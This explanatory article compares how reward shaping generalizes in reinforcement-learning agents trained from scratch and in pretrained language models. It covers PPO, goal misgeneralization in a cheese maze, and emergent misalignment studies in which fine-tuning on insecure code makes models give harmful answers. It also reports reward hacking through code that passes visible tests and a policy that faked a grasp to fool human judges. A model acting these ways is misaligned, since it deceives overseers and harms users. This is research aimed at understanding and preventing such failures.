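# How behavior shaping generalizes in reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch

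## Shaping behavior by reward, with and without pretraining

Behavior shaping means changing what a learning system tends to do by choosing its rewards, its feedback or the situations it trains in. Engineers apply it to large language models, which have learned to predict an enormous amount of human text before any shaping starts. They also apply it to agents trained from scratch, such as game players, simulated robots and maze solvers, whose neural networks start from random numbers and learn from reward alone. The two kinds of system seem to behave quite differently in situations their training never covered.

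In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model never gave harmful answers to these questions.

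In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The agent practiced for 200 million time steps on 100,000 procedurally generated mazes, all with the cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still navigated competently to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

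A small amount of training changed GPT-4o's behavior in areas the training didn't cover, while a very large amount taught the maze agent one behavior, which was not quite the intended one. This contrast alone doesn't show that pretraining made the difference, because the two also differ in how they were trained and what they can do. GPT-4o learned from written examples and can write anything, while the maze agent learned from reward and can only walk. One possible explanation is the persona selection hypothesis, under which GPT-4o already contained many kinds of character and the new training picked one out, whereas the maze agent had none to pick from.

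### How reward changes a policy

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward $r$. In the maze, the agent sees the state as an image, its actions are moves, and it receives the reward when the mouse reaches the cheese. The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ is the weights of the neural network, the numbers that training adjusts.

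Training aims at a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The agent therefore gets a higher return for reaching the cheese sooner, even without a separate reward for speed. Langosco's group set $\gamma$ to 0.999. If the cheese is worth 10 points, reaching it in 50 steps gives a return of about 9.5, and reaching it in 500 steps gives about 6.1.

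Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, divides the main methods for training a policy from scratch into those that learn the value of states and actions, those that adjust the policy directly, and those that also learn a model of the environment. The maze agent was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that adjusts the policy directly, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is also an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which outputs a probability for each action. The critic outputs a single number that estimates the return still to come from the current state. The difference between that estimate and what then happens shows which actions turned out better or worse than expected.

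That gap is the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$. One round of PPO goes like this. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the environment at once. The algorithm computes an advantage for every action taken. Then it moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $N$ is the number of collected steps, so the whole expression is just an average over them. The gradient term is the change in weights that would make the action more likely in that state. Multiplying by the advantage turns this into a push up for actions that went better than expected and a push down for those that went worse. The algorithm makes several passes over the batch, throws the data away, and starts again with the new policy.

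Several passes over the same data can wreck a policy, so PPO removes the payoff for large changes. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose the mouse turns left at some junction a quarter of the time, and turning left worked out well. The update has a reason to raise that probability to 30%, and no reason to go further until fresh experience comes in. If the ratio drifts in the harmful direction, the minimum keeps the penalty in full. The effect is large. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 as the score of a random policy and 1 as the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. In one task the unclipped method ended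 up far worse than random.

This procedure can only strengthen actions that the policy tries, so an agent with random weights has to find the cheese by chance before it can learn anything about reaching it. The update contains states, actions and advantages, but no term for the designer's purpose, which is to get the agent to the cheese.

### From bowling pigeons to reward models

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that reinforcement lets a trainer mold behavior "almost as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay." The trainer rewards steps toward the desired act instead of waiting for the finished act. To teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer first rewards any movement. To earn later rewards, the dog must turn toward the cupboard, then step nearer to it, then bring its nose close to the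 handle. Skinner estimated that even a beginner could teach this in five minutes.

According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), Skinner first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. The 1951 article was the first to use the term in print. In response, a writer for *Look* magazine brought Skinner a young Dalmatian, Agnes, and challenged him to make her run up a wall. Skinner did it in twenty minutes. He taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge the height of her jumps and rewarded her for reaching higher and higher stripes.

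Working from the photographs half a century later, Peterson suspects that the stripes guided the dog as much as the trainer did. Agnes may have learned to jump at the top stripe rather than to run up the wall, and she would have earned the same meat either way. The maze agent's rewards, seventy years later, likewise did not distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner. Agnes was also not starting from scratch. Peterson points out that Dalmatians are notorious jumpers and doubts that just any dog would have learned so fast.

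In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) applied the idea to machines, using reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots toward behaviors chosen in advance. They got the best results when both the robot's control architecture and the order of training matched the structure of the target behavior. A later paper, *Incremental Robot Shaping*, gives the practical reason that is still most of the method's appeal: the trainer only has to supply a single score for the robot's behavior, which is much easier than supplying a correction at every step.

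Developers today have four ways to shape an agent's behavior. The most direct is through the reward function, the program that computes the agent's score. Developers can reward only the final result, or they can add smaller rewards for progress along the way. The field uses the term "reward shaping" only for adding these smaller rewards. They can backfire, because the agent may learn to collect them and neglect the task. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe to add.

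When behavior is easy to recognize but hard to write a formula for, developers can learn the reward from human comparisons. People watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. The agent then learns behavior that looks good to the judges, which may not be the behavior they wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 case in which a policy being trained to grab a ball with a claw instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

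Choosing the training levels does not change the reward. A level is one instance of an environment, such as a single maze, and a developer who generates levels with a program decides what varies among them and what stays fixed. In the maze case, the reward was the same wherever the cheese was, but during training it was always in the corner.

The remaining way to shape an agent's behavior is to train it again, with a new reward or new levels, after it has already learned something. The insecure-code training was a later round of this sort, since GPT-4o had already been through two kinds of training before Betley's group trained it.

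### Pretraining, and what "from scratch" leaves out

Those two kinds are pretraining and post-training. A language model's network also begins with random weights. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of human writing. This produces a base model, which can continue a medical textbook, a love letter or a villain's monologue. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, commonly with example conversations followed by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human feedback. This last step can use PPO, the same algorithm that trained the mouse. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same clipped formula for PPO, with the text so far as the state and the next fragment as the action.

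Since the update rule can be identical, the difference most likely comes from the policy each agent has when shaping begins. The mouse initially acts at random, whereas the language model already produces fluent replies of many kinds, good and bad, so reward only has to make some of them more common. A network's pretrained prior is the knowledge and tendencies it brings from earlier training on other data.

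An agent trained from scratch has no such prior. Its network starts from random weights and learns only from reward in its environment, without human text, recordings of human play, or weights copied from a network trained on anything else. People still influence the agent by writing the reward function, choosing the network's architecture and building the levels. An agent whose reward is learned from human comparisons still counts as trained from scratch, because the judges' opinions reach it only as a score, not as examples to copy.

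Some systems sit near the line:

- A frozen vision encoder is a network that has already trained on other images and whose weights then stay fixed. It converts the camera picture into features, and the rest of the agent learns from reward. Strictly, such an agent is not from scratch. The encoder contains no information about what to do, but it does affect which cues are easy to pick up, and that matters a great deal when the question is whether an agent will follow the cheese or the corner.
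- Demonstrations put an agent clearly outside the definition, even if a brief phase of imitation comes before a very long phase of reinforcement learning. They show the agent what to do, and the demonstrators' habits come along with the skill.
- A human-designed curriculum, which orders the levels from easy to hard, leaves an agent inside. No record of human behavior enters the network. A good deal of human knowledge about the task gets in through the ordering, though, just as Skinner's plan for the cupboard did.

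### Skill, goal and spillover

"Does the shaping generalize?" runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same agent.

Capability misgeneralization occurs when an agent no longer acts competently in a new situation. For example, an agent that has memorized one route through a maze will do badly if it starts from a different square.

The cheese agent could still solve mazes, but it went to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently toward something other than the intended goal.

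Langosco and colleagues gave the distinction a formal test. Record the path $\tau$ that an agent takes in the new situation, and compare two explanations of it. Either something with a goal produced the path, or a fixed rule with no goal did:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

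The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and includes the probability that an agent pursuing each goal would move this way. The second runs over "devices" $d$, simple rules that map what is in view to a move. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation but $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average.

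The researchers tried the test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave paths that headed straight for the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths that reached the real goal. Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route scored 0.07. The test works in this toy setting, but it needs a list of candidate goals and a weight for each, and the sums become intractable in any large environment. For the maze agent itself, the researchers inferred the goal from where the mouse went.

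The distinction matters because the two failures can call for opposite remedies. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans using learned models of its environment and of reward. Improving the environment model should make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward model is wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. More training of the usual sort could therefore fix the first failure and worsen the second.

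The remaining question is whether shaping one behavior changes others that nobody trained. What happened to GPT-4o fits neither kind of misgeneralization. The model remained competent, and Betley and colleagues distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralization because they describe its harmful answers as diffuse and not directed at any goal. To run a matching experiment on an agent trained from scratch, researchers could start with a player that has several separate habits, reward it for changing one of them, and check whether the others changed. A mouse that can only walk is a poor subject because it has hardly any other behavior to change. If small agents show no spillover, the reason could be that they lack a store of characters, or that they had no other behavior to measure.

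## How a little training changes a language model broadly

The spillover in GPT-4o is called emergent misalignment, which means that training a language model on one narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly in areas the training never touched. Betley and colleagues removed every mention of security from the users' requests in their 6,000 examples, and each answer was only code, with no comment that admitted the flaw or hinted at a motive. They then repeatedly asked the trained model eight open-ended questions and had the original GPT-4o grade the answers for harm.

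The 20% rate of harmful answers applies to those eight questions. On the researchers' wider set of 48 questions, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The rate also depends on how capable the model is. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, while GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, gave harmful answers about 50% of the time.

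Betley's group trained three other kinds of model for comparison. One was trained on secure code, and another was trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. None of them became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third kind's result means the insecure code alone can't be the cause. The researchers suspect the cause is the intent that the examples imply, because slipping a flaw into the code of someone who didn't ask for one looks malicious.

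Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley's group also told a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations included a lot of 666s and 911s. They trained GPT-4o on 14,927 of these sequences without the instruction. GPT-4o again gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, most often when the questions were in the same format as the training data. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been given the evil instruction had almost no effect.

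Training can change a language model broadly even without written examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. A grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance, and the models became broadly misaligned. This weakens the explanation that GPT-4o and the maze agent generalized differently because GPT-4o learned from examples and the maze agent from reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward, though only a number, can have this broad effect because it draws on something the model already represents.

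That something seems to be there before post-training. Betley's group trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It answered every question with code, so the researchers embedded their questions in a web application for it to complete. In that setting it gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained version did. The counts are hard to interpret, though, because a script that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

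### Training examples as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of the persona selection hypothesis, which they credit to many earlier writers. In their account, a network that learns to predict human text has to model the people in it, so pretraining teaches it to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it talks with a user. Training on a new example should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

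A stricter version treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense of probability theory. Let $h$ be a hypothesis about who is answering, $x$ the request and $y$ the answer in the training example. The probability of each hypothesis then changes by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid x, y) = \frac{P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(y \mid x, h')}$$

An invented example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose there are only three candidates for the author of the Assistant's code before the training, and the user never asks for insecure code.

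| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Saboteur | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Novice | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

For two independent examples, we multiply each candidate's starting probability by the square of its chance of producing one such example. This gives 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081 for the saboteur, 0.0018 for the novice and 0.000097 for the engineer. Dividing by the total gives the saboteur a probability of about 0.81.

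If a saboteur gives a harmful answer to some unrelated question half the time, and the other two characters never do, the two examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from 0.5% to about 41%, although neither had anything to do with that question. The behavior spreads because each character has a set of behaviors, so examples that make a character more likely also make its other behaviors more likely.

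The packages matter even with unlimited data. A fourth character might be a kind and honest helper whose only quirk is writing insecure code 90% of the time. This character fits the examples exactly as well as the saboteur does, so the examples can't change how likely one is relative to the other. If the helper starts out a hundred times less likely than the saboteur, it is still a hundred times less likely after 6,000 examples. That ratio depends only on what the model learned before.

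GPT-4o still answered most questions harmlessly after 6,000 examples, although the arithmetic, taken literally, implies that the saboteur should have been almost certain by then. The character the model learned may usually behave well in public, or gradient updates may only loosely resemble Bayes' rule.

### Changing the request instead of the answer

If the user asks for insecure code, the engineer, the saboteur and the novice will all write it. Training on that code therefore multiplies each one's starting probability by the same number, so their relative probabilities don't change. This would explain why the models trained on requested insecure code stayed harmless.

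In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a technique. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then remove it when the model is in use. In a toy case, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. One of the datasets showed only bad taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

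The prompt's wording has to describe the trait. A very similar instruction about writing code that didn't mention subtle errors didn't help. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these invented associations worked only after the model had learned them. So the protection depends on what the model already knows about the character in the prompt, and an agent without such knowledge would not be protected this way.

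Tan's group attributes the effect to reduced surprise: when the prompt already makes the trait likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. But the trait can remain in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against data that otherwise led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. The inoculated models never identified as Hitler without a prompt, but did so in 90% of answers with the inoculation prompt. Their rate of general misalignment without a prompt was 2%, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation, but it rose to 13% under some test prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a suppressed behavior returns most strongly under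 prompts that the network represents most like the inoculation prompt.

### Personas inside the network

The characters are so far an interpretation of behavior, but researchers have also looked for them in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Wang's group used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to one recognizable kind of text. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data. The group picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in misaligned models, then tested each by steering, which means adding the feature to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes.

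Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed bad answers in the misaligned models. Marks and colleagues point out that in pretraining text this feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Training on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This makes sense if the well-behaved Assistant was still available and only had to be selected again.

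Marks and colleagues also use research on persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Telling a model to show a trait and training that causes the trait both shift its activations along that trait's vector, so training seems to work similarly to asking the model to play a different character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the default Assistant, and all three models ordered them on this measure in nearly the same way. For Gemma 2, the researchers could also run the same texts through the base model, and the main directions along which the roles differed were nearly identical. This shows that the distinctions between the roles existed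 before post-training, but not that the base model would play them equally well by itself, because the post-trained model wrote the texts.

Two studies from the second half of 2026 test the causal effect of these structures. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The difference in activations gave a small set of persona directions that were largely the same across four unrelated topics. Blocking those directions throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the model that had not been trained on bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment did not isolate their effect on how misalignment spreads beyond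 it. Because Nadaf found the directions in a post-trained model, they may not come from pretraining.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the features. In four open models, they found features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation that grew stronger with bad training. A single feature could raise misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from this material caused emergent misalignment, but training on the documents themselves did not reliably do so. Stories about villains may therefore not be enough. The Assistant itself may have to give the villain's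 answers, or the text may have to be in the style of a language model; the experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities.

### Similarity instead of personas

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that researchers attribute too much to personas. They see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization, in which a model applies what it learned to inputs it represents similarly to its training data. If so, bad behavior should fade as inputs become less similar to that data, whereas a model that had switched entirely to an evil character should give bad answers wherever that character would.

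To test this, Li and colleagues collected 822 real user questions that leave room for an evil answer. Before any bad training, they measured how far the network's representation of each question lay from the average of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to that average later drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The models showed almost no such pattern before the bad training. The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using the best-performing layer of each network.

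Li's group also tested the effect of format by rewriting the same content as either advice or code, and the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. They found no universal "misalignment direction." In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Their most direct argument against personas comes from comparing trained models with models that were simply told to be evil. In the instructed models, distance and evil were almost unrelated on average, though the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Still, the trained models' behavior is hard to explain as a complete change of character. A character that appears mainly in familiar settings would fit better, and Betley's group had already seen more harmful answers when questions resembled the training data.

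The requested-code models are hard to explain with the similarity account, because the same code did little harm when the user had asked for it. Changing the request does shift the training data in the network's representation, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the shift is large enough to explain the result. The result also did not hold in Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, where requested insecure code led to 4.5–8.0% misaligned answers and unrequested code to 1.8–5.2%, the reverse of what the persona account predicts.

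The two accounts can also work together, with similarity between personas determining how far a behavior spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviors, including flattery and putting the word "goblin" into answers. Each model learned its behavior under one of 15 standing instructions, such as to be playful. The further an instruction moved the network's activations from those of its default persona, the more the behavior stayed confined to that instruction, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models they started from.

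Zhao's group then used unrelated web text to train a model to answer under the playful instruction just as it does by default, changing only its persona. After that, they taught it reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The gap in reward hacking between the training instruction and other instructions fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero, so the behavior had spread completely.

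### Measuring the spread, and what personas leave out

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to measure spread that doesn't depend on what causes it. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of a behavior in the area of training and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another area. Across five models and many training settings, they found

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

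where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The slope $\beta$ says how strongly the behavior carries over. For each pair of areas, such as medical advice and home repairs, one line fitted all the models well. Predicting a model that the fit had left out was harder, especially for unsafe advice.

Training for less time or with a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, so the behavior spread less only when the model learned it less. Changing only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice but not for flattery. Researchers could draw the same plot for any agent with two measurable habits, pretrained or not.

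Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. The possibilities range from a network that acts as a neutral simulator, with every goal belonging to the character, to one that has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. They consider the strict conditioning view too strong, partly because of an experiment with a coin flip. The text, written as the user's message, said that heads would lead to a pleasant task and tails to a request to help poison a city's water supply, and it stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's, which wouldn't be expected if the network only predicted text.

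They also warn that the evidence from model internals may be biased, because features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later. Researchers may therefore mostly find features that fit the theory. They also expect that much longer post-training could teach a model goals that belong to no persona, since networks trained from scratch learn to pursue goals from reward alone.

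## Why reward alone does not fix what an agent will pursue

Reward often does not determine what an agent trained from scratch ends up pursuing. A reward function defines which policies are best, but training stops short of the best policy, and policies with different goals can earn the same reward in every level the agent sees.

### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step and gains a 3-point bonus for each step toward the goal. A step forward followed by a step back then earns a net 1 point, and the agent can repeat the pair forever.

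The remedy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* is to charge for the way back. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that should be higher the closer the state is to success. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, and $\gamma$ is 1, shaping adds 3 points for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. These cancel, so the two steps together still lose 2 points, as they would with no bonus.

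The same thing happens on any path. A bonus at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ toward the return, so the first two bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)=\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_0)$$

and the potential of the state in between drops out. Over an episode of $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

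If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping of this kind therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the best policies stay the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus guarantees this when the designer doesn't know how the environment works.

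A good potential can still speed learning a great deal, because the agent gets a useful signal before it first reaches the goal. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store an estimated return for each action, the bonuses have the same effect as using the potentials as the initial estimates. The designer in effect gives the agent a first guess, which experience then corrects.

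### What the guarantee leaves open

A neural network in training is only approximately optimal. Shaping lowers every return equally, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. But there are many such policies, and shaping bonuses can change which one training finds, or whether it finds any.

Even a perfect potential can fail to help, depending on the learner's initial value estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true value of each state as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. A learner whose initial estimates were all 0 quickly found its way across the grid, but learners with initial estimates of 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

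Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, ran the test with PPO. Their agent saw only the squares near it and had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, and another measured the shortest walkable path. With the wider of two fields of view, the average success rate over the course of training was 0.56 without shaping, 0.84 with the path potential and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. (The last difference is within the noise.)

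The straight-line potential also more than doubled early deaths, from 22.5% of episodes to 53.3%. These potentials are negative until the episode ends and zero at the end, so falling into lava halfway to the goal earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total however it ends, so dying has no advantage. But PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches, where falling into lava can earn a larger bonus than moving toward the goal.

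In a variant with walls instead of lava and a narrower view, three of ten runs with the path potential looped and never learned the task, although every unshaped run learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation for the loops, and it failed. They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, and none of 20 agents learned anything except to circle, much like the bicycle agent.

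Many bonuses used in practice lack the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots used simpler bonuses. The rewards that language models wrote for agents in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also lack it.

Potential-based shaping also gives an agent no basis for preferring one of two equally rewarded goals. The designer of the cheese maze could add a potential that rises as the mouse nears the cheese. But the cheese is always in the corner during training, so a policy that heads for the corner would receive the same bonuses as one that heads for the cheese.

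### When several goals earn the same reward

Langosco and colleagues compare this situation to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behavior. Two different reward functions can rank all policies the same way, for example when one is double the other. This ambiguity is harmless, and potential-based shaping relies on it. Ambiguity is harmful when two goals lead to the same behavior in every training situation but different behavior in some later one. The agent's success in training then doesn't reveal which goal it has learned, and the reward did not favor one over the other.

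When several solutions fit the reward equally well, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others. In a pretrained model, earlier learning can determine the choice, as when the same insecure code could come from either a saboteur or a well-meaning helper. In an agent trained from scratch, the choice depends only on the architecture, the algorithm, the format of the input and chance.

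Chance can change what an agent learns to pursue, even when the reward stays the same. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simple maze and then made them choose between an object with the target's color and one with its shape. The agents had learned to detect the target through one arbitrary color channel of the image. Repeating the training with a different random seed, which changes only the random numbers used, could change their preference.

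Langosco and colleagues expect agents to tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. In one of their environments, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training where keys were scarce, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Agents succeed at collecting keys more often than at opening chests. In an actor-critic method such as PPO, the critic could reinforce this behavior. Once it had learned to associate keys with opening chests, picking up a key would immediately raise the estimated return, and PPO would strengthen the actions that led to it.

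Evolution provides an analogy, since it selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures that care about food and love. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. Poor training levels may therefore not be the only reason an agent pursues a proxy, since doing so can help a limited learner earn more of the true reward.

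The 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives a geometric argument that training favors simpler goals. Among networks with three weights, those that pursue a given goal form a surface if the goal fixes one weight and a line if it fixes two. Training that wanders through the space of weights is more likely to hit the surface than the line, so a goal that takes fewer weights to specify should be more likely to be learned, other things being equal. The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiments.

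One reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how much space each solution fills. An example in the post fits this. An agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It first chopped every tree in sight, and later learned to stop when about six were left because chopping them all reduced its reward. In the cheese maze, going to the corner never reduces reward during training, so reward would not push an agent that learns this first to change.

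Both arguments depend on what counts as simple for a given network, which nobody can yet determine in advance for a large one. Mathematicians have made more progress with small systems. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied controllers for systems that follow linear equations, trained by the policy-gradient method. How well such a controller handled unseen starting states depended on how much of the state space the system explored from the starting states used in training. A designer can therefore influence how behavior generalizes by choosing those starting states, without changing the reward.

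### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made the problem precise by classifying levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible.

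Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Returns run from 0 to 1. Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over the training levels, but since no real training run is perfect, assume it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that maximum. The group's theorem about ordinary training is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is best for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

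$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V_{\text{train}}(\pi')-\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-\beta C$$

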